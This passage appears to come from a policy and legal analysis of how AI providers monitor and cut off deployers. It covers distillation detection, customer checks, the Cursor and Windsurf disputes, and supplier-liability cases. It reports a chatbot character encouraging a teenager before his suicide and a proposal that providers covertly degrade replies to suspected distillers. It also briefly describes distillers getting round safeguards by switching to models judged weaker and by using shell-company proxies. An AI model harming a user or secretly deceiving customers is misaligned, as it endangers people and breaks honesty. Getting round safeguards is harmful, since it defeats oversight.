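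Even after a good second check, more than a third of the flags are wrong. The provider should therefore let a deployer reply before permanently cutting it off, unless the danger is immediate. The second check also clears about ten guilty deployers that the detector had caught, so the provider should keep watching the deployers it clears. The work is manageable, since reviewing 1,094 deployers at three hours each would occupy about two employees for a year.

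A single flag can still justify a smaller step, such as holding one reply or blocking one end user. The deployer's other users keep their service, and the provider can reverse the decision quickly.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a less defensible recommendation, that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This would make the replies less useful for training without revealing that the provider had noticed. But it would repeat Masters' mistake of trimming orders instead of asking questions. If the provider acted on flags like these, more than nine out of ten recipients would be honest deployers, who would get worse answers without knowing why and could not appeal.

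Some safeguards apply to every customer, so the provider doesn't have to guess which ones are honest. For example, Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the saved text less useful for training another model. Honest developers also lose some detail that might have helped them find errors.

### Sharing signals between providers

Independent evidence about a customer could come from another provider that has dealt with it. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and the three agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity. This makes it easier to detect a company that spreads its requests among several providers.

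Sharing also makes it harder to exploit the least careful provider. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities because the model's safeguards made the attempts less effective. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. A warning from Anthropic could have helped the other company, but Anthropic also needed to protect its own older model.

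Sharing warnings can spread one provider's mistake to others. Suppose one provider wrongly flags a security company and passes on its name, and a second closes the company's account because of the warning. A third then treats the two providers' actions as independent confirmation, although both rest on the same mistake. Providers should share the evidence behind a warning, such as a stolen card or a network address, and each should investigate before cutting off the customer. They should also pass on corrections, or a customer may stay on competitors' lists after the first provider has cleared it.

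Competition law is a further obstacle, because rival providers that agree on which customers to refuse may be organizing an illegal boycott, even if their motive is safety. Anthropic has asked the US government to clarify the antitrust rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). The drug distributors' clearinghouse partly addresses the antitrust problem by hiding each company's sales from its competitors. American banks have a clearer legal basis for cooperating, since Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets them share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing and protects them from liability if they follow its conditions.

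### Privacy and contracts that keep no data

Monitoring can expose information that deployers and end users have good reason to keep private. A deployer may put its most valuable ideas in its instructions to the model, and the provider may sell a competing product. A law firm's requests may contain clients' secrets, and end users tell chatbots about illnesses and family problems. Anthropic learned enough from requests forwarded by Moonshot and DeepSeek to describe several people's work in the September report, although these people had probably never agreed to use Claude.

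Some businesses negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or replies after processing a request. The provider can still run a classifier while it handles the request and keep only the score. But it cannot go back and read the conversation, so a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a high score came from a criminal or from a hospital's security team.

Under zero retention, a provider can still monitor accounts using records other than conversations. In the February case, the evidence linking accounts to companies consisted largely of network addresses, payment details and timing. Keeping such records is less intrusive than reading messages, but it does not guarantee anonymity, since Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

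Providers can protect conversations by having a model summarize them, so that reviewers see general topics and read the originals only if a summary raises concern. Anthropic described a tool of this kind, Clio, in 2024. Clio groups similar conversations and removes personal details. It helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. But a summary can omit the one sentence that matters, and even a general summary may reveal a trade secret. Grouping is also better at finding large campaigns than at finding a single dangerous user.

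The deployer could instead run the checks itself and report only serious cases. It knows its product and end users better than the provider does, and the conversations stay on its own systems. This suits a hospital or a bank with competent compliance staff, but it wouldn't catch a proxy service, which would report that all was well. A deployer also can't see that a hundred other accounts are sending similar requests. The provider would need to test the checks from outside, for example by sending forbidden requests through the product to see whether the deployer notices.

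Another compromise is to keep only flagged traffic. This stores far fewer conversations, but in the example above, 999 of the 1,094 deployers whose data the provider kept would be honest. It also discards everything the classifier misses, so if investigators later discover that an apparently ordinary request belonged to a distillation campaign, they can't search for earlier examples. The provider might instead store all traffic in encrypted form for a short period and open it only after a second person approves a written reason. Customers would still have to trust the provider, and this would not satisfy a contract that forbids any storage.

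Providers would do best to combine these options according to risk. Zero retention is a reasonable request from a deployer with verified staff, a clear purpose and its own tested checks, but not from a new customer that will not explain its business, particularly if it wants access to sensitive abilities.

### Borrowing customer checks from banks

Banks must verify who their customers are and what they intend to do with their accounts, a practice called know-your-customer. Several proposals would extend these checks to AI. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power verify customers who buy enough of it to train the most advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

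Both proposals concern computing power, and a company that distills Claude or builds a toy may need only access to a finished model. The same checks could apply there:

| What a bank does | Equivalent for a model provider | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the customer's identity | Verifies the business and the person opening the account | Does not stop someone using an honest customer's stolen key |
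| Identifies the owners of a company, generally anyone with 25% or more | Finds out whether an excluded company owns or controls the customer | Owners can hide behind shell companies or other people |
| Asks about the purpose of the account | Asks what the product does, who will use it, and whether the customer resells access | A dishonest customer can lie |
| Monitors payments and reports suspicious ones to the government | Compares traffic with the stated purpose | Requires some access to traffic, and no agency has the job of receiving all such reports |

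The ownership check could have helped in the MiniMax case. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The shell company did not disclose its owner. A provider that insisted on knowing the owner could have refused the account without proving distillation.

Asking customers about their purpose is useful even though they can lie, because the provider can compare the answer with the traffic. If a customer says it runs a homework app for children but sends thousands of advanced programming tasks, it has to explain the difference. An honest security company can describe its work in advance, so a reviewer will know why its requests look like hacking.

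Customer checks can also make a classifier's flags more reliable by narrowing the search. Suppose checks on ownership and purpose identify 1,000 deployers with unexplained problems, 50 of which are misusing the model. The same detector would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 10 of the other 950, so 83 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 9 percent when it screens all 100,000 deployers. The provider could investigate this group first, but it would still have to monitor the other 99,000, which include 50 more deployers misusing the model.

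Full checks on every customer would be excessive. A student testing an idea with a few dollars of credit poses little risk and may not have a registered business or a suitable identity document. A provider could ask for more information when a customer's use grows, or when the customer wants to resell access or use sensitive abilities. The provider would have to count linked accounts together, since the 24,000 accounts in the February case averaged so few exchanges that many might have stayed below any per-account limit.

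Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities and money-transfer businesses, because checking the customers cost more than their accounts were worth. A model provider might similarly find it cheaper to refuse all small security companies than to work out which are genuine. Regulators could discourage this by requiring providers to give a specific reason for each refusal and to count mistaken refusals as well as missed misuse.

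## Cursor: cutting off a customer owned by a competitor

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to stop supplying the code editor Cursor because of who had bought it. Cursor had been open about who it was, unlike the resellers with their fake accounts, and OpenAI did not accuse it of misusing any model. But SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had taken over Musk's AI developer xAI in February and completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, so Cursor's owner now sold the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. The cut-off never took effect, but the decision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a provider is protecting the public or its own business.

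### Seventy-six days' notice

On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, and proposed ending supply on November 12. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited two earlier breaches. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing.

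OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. It also decided, with immediate effect, not to supply any future models, including the unreleased Astra. OpenAI explained that more capable models gave it a greater responsibility to ensure customers followed its terms. According to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

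Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the companies were talking. He added that Cursor had for years treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Neither man's reported reply addressed the two breaches.

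A help page from OpenAI listed three ways for developers to keep using its models inside Cursor:

- They could enter their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI directly.
- They could install an extension for Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.
- They could connect through an account with an intermediary such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure.

A personal key or an intermediary's account worked only for chat and agent tasks on the developer's own computer, not for autocomplete, cloud agents, or Cursor's command-line tool.

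OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new agreement that the two companies announced on December 2. SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week, and the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and said the agreement contains stronger protections over the use of its models and their output, but it did not say what the protections are.

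### A prediction about the new owner

OpenAI's evidence concerned Musk's other companies. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and praised its team. Still, an owner's record can be a red flag, just as the manager's past was at Platte Valley Family Pharmacy, a McKesson customer.

The xAI admission was the stronger of the two pieces of evidence because Musk made it under oath and it concerned the kind of misuse that OpenAI feared. SpaceX would also have a new opportunity for such misuse, since developers' requests and OpenAI's replies pass through Cursor's software. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Cursor and Musk's AI developers had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, in July. The Twitter breach is harder to weigh because OpenAI did not specify in its statement which terms Twitter broke.

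In the drug trade, a red flag calls for an inquiry. OpenAI could have asked SpaceX to keep the replies of OpenAI's models away from the people who train Grok, to allow an audit, and to accept a penalty for any breach. It is unclear whether OpenAI asked for any of this before August 28. The December agreement suggests that conditions could meet at least some of OpenAI's concerns, since the record of Musk's companies had not changed since August.

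OpenAI had a fair reason to give notice before negotiating. If it had let the cancellation period pass, it might have lost the right to leave and most of its bargaining power. It kept that right by giving long notice, and did little immediate harm to developers because it continued supply. The public announcement was less clearly necessary. Developers had to plan for a shutoff that never came, and some may have switched tools.

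The alternatives on the help page would only partly have addressed OpenAI's stated worry. A developer with a personal key would still have sent requests and read replies in SpaceX's software, so SpaceX might still have been able to collect them. OpenAI would have had a direct contract with each developer, but that would have given it little power over SpaceX. Two of the three alternatives would also have made Cursor's customers direct customers of OpenAI.

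Anthropic, by contrast, increased its support for Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. State of AI points out that Anthropic arguably had broader grounds for dropping Cursor. Its terms forbid customers to build competing products, and in January 2026 it had cut off xAI engineers who were using Claude through Cursor. But Anthropic has been buying computing power from SpaceX since May, and Cursor is an important outlet for Claude. Anthropic has not given its reasons, so we can only guess whether these ties influenced its decision. If they did, Anthropic was in a similar position to a distributor that hesitates to question a large customer.

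### Windsurf, a year earlier

Anthropic had been much quicker to act against another code editor, Windsurf. In the spring of 2025, news organizations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In June, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3 model capacity it had been selling directly to Windsurf, which then had to ask users to bring their own API keys. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

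| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Competing owner | OpenAI, expected but never the owner | SpaceX, after a completed purchase |
| Main reason given | Odd to supply a competitor; scarce computing power | Past breaches by the owner's other companies |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days, later extended |
| Outcome | Access restored after a different company bought Windsurf | New agreement before any cut-off |

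The sale to OpenAI fell through in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business, which regained full access to Claude. Windsurf had lost most of its supply because of a sale that was never completed. Anthropic could have waited for the sale to close, as OpenAI did with Cursor, or given customers a few weeks to adjust.

Kaplan at least gave a candid, commercial reason and did not suggest that Windsurf was dangerous, so another provider had no cause to treat it as a risk. OpenAI's explanation was more damaging to SpaceX's reputation and harder for outsiders to check.

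### What the standard contracts promise

Cursor was a large customer with a custom contract, but most deployers accept standard terms. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer it reasonably believes has violated them, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Anthropic can also suspend service if one of its own vendors stops supplying something the service needs. ConductAtlas quotes the June 2025 version, in which Anthropic accepts "no liability" for the customer's losses from a suspension, including lost profits and data. Anthropic describes warning customers in some cases, but does not clearly promise a warning before every suspension.

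A provider can also let a contract expire. OpenAI's business terms require notice of non-renewal "at least thirty days before the start of the next Renewal Term", according to ConductAtlas. That protects a deployer from a sudden cutoff, but thirty days may be too short to replace a model in a complicated product. The deployer has to test the new model, rewrite the instructions written for the old one and perhaps warn its own customers, who may have been promised longer notice.

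A provider might also keep the contract but withdraw a feature. Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, the company notifies a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give thirty days' notice if it does. This right does not cover features OpenAI offers for testing. Leaving also does little for a customer that wanted the lost feature and cannot find it elsewhere.

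Anthropic's terms for schools require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, "including to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". Its general commercial terms contain a similar duty. A deployer must therefore answer questions, but it has no right to hear the evidence and reply before it loses access. It can ask Anthropic or OpenAI to reconsider, but the company that made the decision also hears the appeal.

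A pharmacy that loses its distributor is in much the same position as a company cut off by its model provider. In both cases, the private supplier owes its customer whatever their contract and general law provide. The government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away a license, so a pharmacy that loses its DEA registration normally gets written charges, a hearing and an appeal to a court.

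The European Union's rules on switching cloud providers do not help either because, as Constantin observes, they protect customers who choose to leave, not those whom a provider drops. A regulation the EU adopted in 2019 did more for small businesses that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. A platform that closed a seller's account generally had to give thirty days' notice and a statement of reasons, and let the seller clarify the facts through an internal complaints process. It could act faster when the law required it or when the seller had repeatedly broken its terms. A similar rule would suit ordinary disputes between model providers and deployers.

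### When the customer is the government

Providers usually have more power than deployers, but the reverse was true in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and used Claude on classified networks. It later demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

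Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would apply the label, which keeps a supplier's products out of certain military work. On the same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

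The government, like OpenAI in its case against SpaceX, relied on a prediction. It argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation the company disapproved of. Its evidence was mainly that Anthropic had insisted on its own limits. Anthropic answered that it could not disable or alter the model once it was running on the department's systems.

Anthropic could take this dispute to court because the Constitution restricts the government, and it sued in March. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another statute, while it considered the company's challenge. Anthropic therefore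 remained shut out of Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies. It is unclear whether the courts or the two sides have since resolved the dispute.

The dispute shows that a provider may suffer serious harm for enforcing its rules against a powerful customer. If a statute had forbidden Anthropic to supply a model for either purpose, it could have told the department that it had no choice, much as a distributor's compliance staff can point to a fixed limit. A provider doesn't have that protection when the duty comes only from its own policy. But a government can exempt itself from the duties it writes into law, so a statute might have left Anthropic in the same position.

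The case also weakens the assumption that customers can always switch suppliers when they are cut off. The department had another supplier within hours, but Anthropic could not replace the federal government as a customer, and the label also threatened its business with military contractors. When either side can do that much damage, the other has a stronger claim to reasons and a hearing.

### Safety as cover for excluding a rival

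A duty to police customers could make it easier for a provider to defend cutting one off. A provider that wants to weaken a competing product can say that the product's owner is untrustworthy, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the planned withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

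A distributor that dropped a pharmacy gave up its profit, π, to avoid an expected penalty, p × F. A provider may also gain a profit, G, from users who move from the deployer's product to its own. If it cares only about money, it drops the deployer when

p × F + G > π

Suppose a provider earns $10 million a year from supplying a code editor, and expects to earn $12 million from users who would switch to its own editor after a cut-off. It gains by cutting off the customer even if there is no risk of misuse. If the switching users are worth only $4 million, it gains only if the expected penalty it avoids exceeds $6 million. Distributors usually did not compete with the pharmacies they supplied, so G, the earnings from switching users, was close to zero, and their records are poor evidence of how a supplier treats a rival.

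G was probably modest in Cursor's case, because OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 percent of its traffic and developers who preferred Claude could stay with Cursor. OpenAI also gave up any gain from excluding Cursor when it signed the December agreement. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, such as getting better terms from SpaceX, but these facts make exclusion a less convincing explanation.

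The reply to this worry is that any supplier may choose its customers. OpenAI invests in its models and need not help a competitor use them, any more than a newspaper must print a rival's articles. A duty to supply customers could also be dangerous if a provider had to prove misuse before refusing access to a model with serious hacking abilities.

American competition law largely favors the supplier. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognized a business's general right to choose whom it deals with, as long as it does not aim to create or maintain a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization, limits that right only for a company that has monopoly power or is dangerously close to gaining it.

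Even a monopolist rarely has to deal with a rival. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a shared ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at the public price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it described that case as near the outer limit of liability. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court required a rival to show that the monopolist had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship, and that doing so made no business sense except as a way to harm competition.

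Cursor could have shown a relationship of nearly four years. It would have had trouble showing the rest, because it could offer its users competing models and OpenAI had a plausible reason to distrust SpaceX.

European law places more duties on a dominant company. In *United Brands* (1978), a banana supplier stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had joined an advertising campaign for a rival brand. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company may not stop supplying an established customer that follows normal commercial practice and whose orders are "in no way out of the ordinary". The American drug rule is nearly the opposite, since it requires a supplier to act when an order is unusual.

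In 2025, the same court ruled on Google's Android Auto, a system for using phone apps in cars. It held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outside developers may break the law by refusing to let an app work with it, even if the app could survive without access. The company can justify the refusal by showing a real threat to the platform's security. A model sold to any business with a credit card looks like an open platform, so in Europe a dominant provider might have to prove its safety reason for refusing a customer. But a claimant would first have to show that the provider was dominant, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models.

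### Published criteria and outside review

Published criteria would make it easier to compare how a provider treats rivals with how it treats everyone else. For example, OpenAI could say that it reviews every deployer whose new owner has broken OpenAI's terms in the past five years, and that it stops supplying the deployer if the owner refuses an audit. Outsiders could then ask whether OpenAI had applied the same rule to an owner that sold no competing model.

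"Violation of the terms" is too broad a criterion, because the terms include both rules that protect other people, such as those on children or hacking, and rules that protect the provider's business, such as the bans on distillation and competing products. The xAI breach that OpenAI cited was of the second kind. OpenAI's concern about Astra was partly of the first kind, but it presented the breach and the concern as one question of trust. A provider should have to say which kind of rule it is enforcing and what evidence it has for each.

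The two kinds of cutoff call for different procedures. If a deployer's product puts people in danger, the provider may have to stop it the same day and hear the deployer's reply afterward, as with FoloToy. If the provider doesn't want to supply a competitor, it can say so and give customers enough notice to move. Windsurf's users would have gained most from such a notice rule. The provider could still choose its customers, but it could not call a cutoff a safety measure in order to shorten the notice or warn other providers about a company that had done nothing dangerous.

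Some cases involve both motives, and a written policy cannot settle them. An outside reviewer with access to the provider's file could ask:

- Did the provider find any misuse by this deployer, or only by companies linked to it?
- Did it offer conditions, such as an audit, before it decided to end supply?
- Has it continued to supply other customers with a similar record?
- Do its internal messages discuss danger, or mainly market share?

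In the Cursor case, the fourth question might have been the most revealing, because no one can answer it from OpenAI's public statement. A reviewer could still get it wrong, since executives who expect a review will write their messages carefully, and a sincere safety decision may also be profitable. The reviewer should therefore focus on whether the evidence supports the stated danger and treat motive as secondary. An owner's record could justify withholding Astra until SpaceX accepted safeguards, even if OpenAI also welcomed the damage to a competitor.

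When reviewing a cut-off, speed matters more than a complete record. The DEA took almost four years to decide the Morris & Dickson case after its judge made a recommendation, and few software companies could survive that long without their main model. A reviewer might have ten business days to decide whether an emergency cut-off should continue, and hold a fuller inquiry only if the two sides still disagree. A yearly check, like the one the opioid settlement's monitor makes, would come too late to help a customer that was wrongly cut off.

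Reviewing every closed account would be impractical when a provider bans thousands of fake ones at a time. A sensible minimum would be to offer review to identified businesses whose products depend on the model, and to make it automatic when the provider or its parent sells a competing product. The provider should pay for these automatic reviews, because a small deployer that has just lost its model may not have the money to challenge the decision.

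## Garcia v. Character Technologies: when a supplier answers for its customer's product

When a customer's product hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether the supplier should pay. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google, which did not run the app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims against both companies to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

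### Why Garcia sued Google

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Setzer downloaded it in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes Garcia's allegations. Within a couple of months her son was addicted to the app, and he withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after the character urged him to "come home" to it.

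Google's connection with Character.AI predates the app. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded Character Technologies, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched the app about a year later.

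In May 2023, Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing and specialized chips in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company partly to get around Google's safety rules.

Character Technologies trained and ran its own model, so it was both developer and deployer. Google was its cloud supplier, investor and, allegedly, the source of its technology. OpenAI's relationship with FoloToy was simpler, since OpenAI supplied a finished model and charged for its use. The ruling therefore applies to an ordinary model provider only by analogy.

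### The maker of a component

Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had made a component of Character.AI. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The component's maker substantially participated in building it into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

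Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient. She explained that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used techniques Google had made public. She also contrasted the case with one in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration did not amount to substantial participation, because most components are meant to work inside a larger product.

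A spokesperson told Law360 that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling may make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for whatever others build with it. He warned that model makers might respond by offering only their own products.

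Goldman's worry goes too far for the second situation, because a provider that sells the same API to everyone participates in a deployer's design even less than the seat maker did. But it is reasonable for the first. If GPT-4o's safeguards weaken in long conversations, an injured child's family could argue that the component was defective before FoloToy put it in a bear. A developer that lets anyone download its model might face the same argument, since it supplies the model itself and not just an idea.

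### Knowledge and assistance

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. An aiding and abetting claim requires an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of it, and substantial assistance in committing it. Carelessness does not count as actual knowledge, but a plaintiff can prove knowledge with indirect evidence.

Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA. Conway reasoned that the allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. But Goldman pointed out that Google's concerns dated from 2021, so Google might have believed that later changes had dealt with them.

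On assistance, Conway distinguished routine services from tailored ones. Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. A standard API looks much more like a routine service, since four of the five providers in PIRG's test asked for little more than a credit card number. A provider that sends engineers to help a deployer tune its product has a weaker defense than one that knows nothing about the deployer.

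### What the ruling did not decide

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true and decide whether they made a plausible case. Google had not yet had a chance to present evidence. The ruling therefore does not establish that Google supplied a component, knew of a defect, or contributed to Setzer's death.

Conway also only partly settled whether Character.AI is a product. She treated it as one where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. And she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment would protect. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

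A defendant has no automatic right to immediately appeal such a ruling, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes, and the parties settled before a trial could test the allegations. A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a CNN report by Duffy, and the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

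In 2026, no American court appears to have held a model supplier liable for a product that another company built on its model. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports a July ruling against Google, but that case concerned false statements by Google's own AI, not a customer's product.

### Sugar for distillers, morphine for a doctor

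American courts have much more experience with suppliers of ordinary goods and drugs than with suppliers of AI models. The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Falcone* (1940) had supplied sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up at illegal stills near Utica, New York. One of the five had refused to give a distiller credit, saying "your business is too risky". A jury convicted all five of conspiring with the distillers.

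The Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the convictions should be reversed. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the evidence showed at most that the suppliers knew how some customers would use the goods, not that they knew the distillers were conspiring with each other. Selling to a known lawbreaker was therefore not enough to make a supplier part of the conspiracy.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. The company sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. In the last six months of 1939, Direct Sales sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. At that rate, he was receiving 300 to 360 times the most morphine an average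 doctor needed.

The company had also had a warning. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics told it that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27 percent of the 204 doctors convicted of drug offenses were its customers, although doctors could choose among more than 1,350 wholesalers. The company made small changes and kept selling:

- It stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets, but continued to offer lots of 500 and 1,000 at a discount.
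- It stopped filling orders from Tate for more than 1,000 tablets, but went on supplying 1,000 at a time.
- When Tate ordered 1,000 tablets of one strength and 100 of another on one form, it sent the 1,000 and advised him to reorder the rest separately. It attached a red sticker encouraging him to plan ahead and use its discounts.
- When the Bureau suggested ending the discounts, it lowered its prices by the same amount.

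Justice Rutledge gave two reasons for treating the wholesaler differently from the sugar sellers. First, morphine was a restricted product with a small lawful market, so an enormous order revealed far more about the buyer than a large order for sugar would. Second, the company had encouraged the sales. Rutledge allowed that a seller that knew of the buyer's wrongdoing might escape a conspiracy charge, even after a long series of sales, if it had done nothing to encourage them.

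Access to a general AI model is closer to sugar than to morphine. Heavy use is normal for a successful product, and a provider that offers volume discounts isn't expanding an illegal market. A model with advanced hacking abilities is more like morphine if the provider supplies it only to verified security professionals. The comparison is imperfect because the law restricted morphine, whereas the provider usually decides who may use such a model.

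### Rochester Drug Cooperative

In 2019, federal prosecutors brought a similar case against Rochester Drug Cooperative, an opioid distributor in New York State and one of the country's largest drug wholesalers. Its oxycodone sales grew from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016. Over the same period, its compliance staff identified about 8,300 potentially suspicious orders, but the company reported four to the DEA.

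The penalties against McKesson and Morris & Dickson were civil, but here prosecutors criminally charged the company, its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, and its former head of compliance with conspiring to distribute drugs illegally. They alleged that managers kept supplying pharmacies they knew were dispensing opioids to people with no medical need, and told compliance staff not to report those pharmacies. The company admitted wrongdoing and paid $20 million under an agreement that deferred its prosecution. The compliance chief pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Doud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison in 2023.

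The case matters for incentives because Doud could not pass a prison sentence on to the company's shareholders. His pay had more than doubled as opioid sales grew. But prosecutors could rely on a law that made the sales themselves a crime, and on warnings from the company's own staff. An executive at a model provider who ignored similar warnings about a toymaker would usually have broken only the provider's own policy.

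### Failing to stop customers

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to sue a supplier that merely failed to stop its customers from causing harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided the Islamic State by knowingly letting it use their platforms.

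The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had given the group the same service they gave everyone else, and the plaintiffs had not connected that service to the nightclub attack. Justice Thomas found no general duty to cut off customers after discovering illegal use. He added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not have amounted to knowing, substantial help with this attack. He wrote that a company could still be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods, and cited Direct Sales as an example.

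In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers who armed Mexican drug cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they helped a dealer break the law. Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, Justice Kagan found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help. Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the gun makers had assisted. The gun makers sold through independent wholesalers, and when Mexico argued that they should have supervised dealers more strictly, it was alleging inaction rather than help.

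| Case | What the supplier knew, or allegedly knew | Connection to a particular wrong | Help beyond ordinary supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
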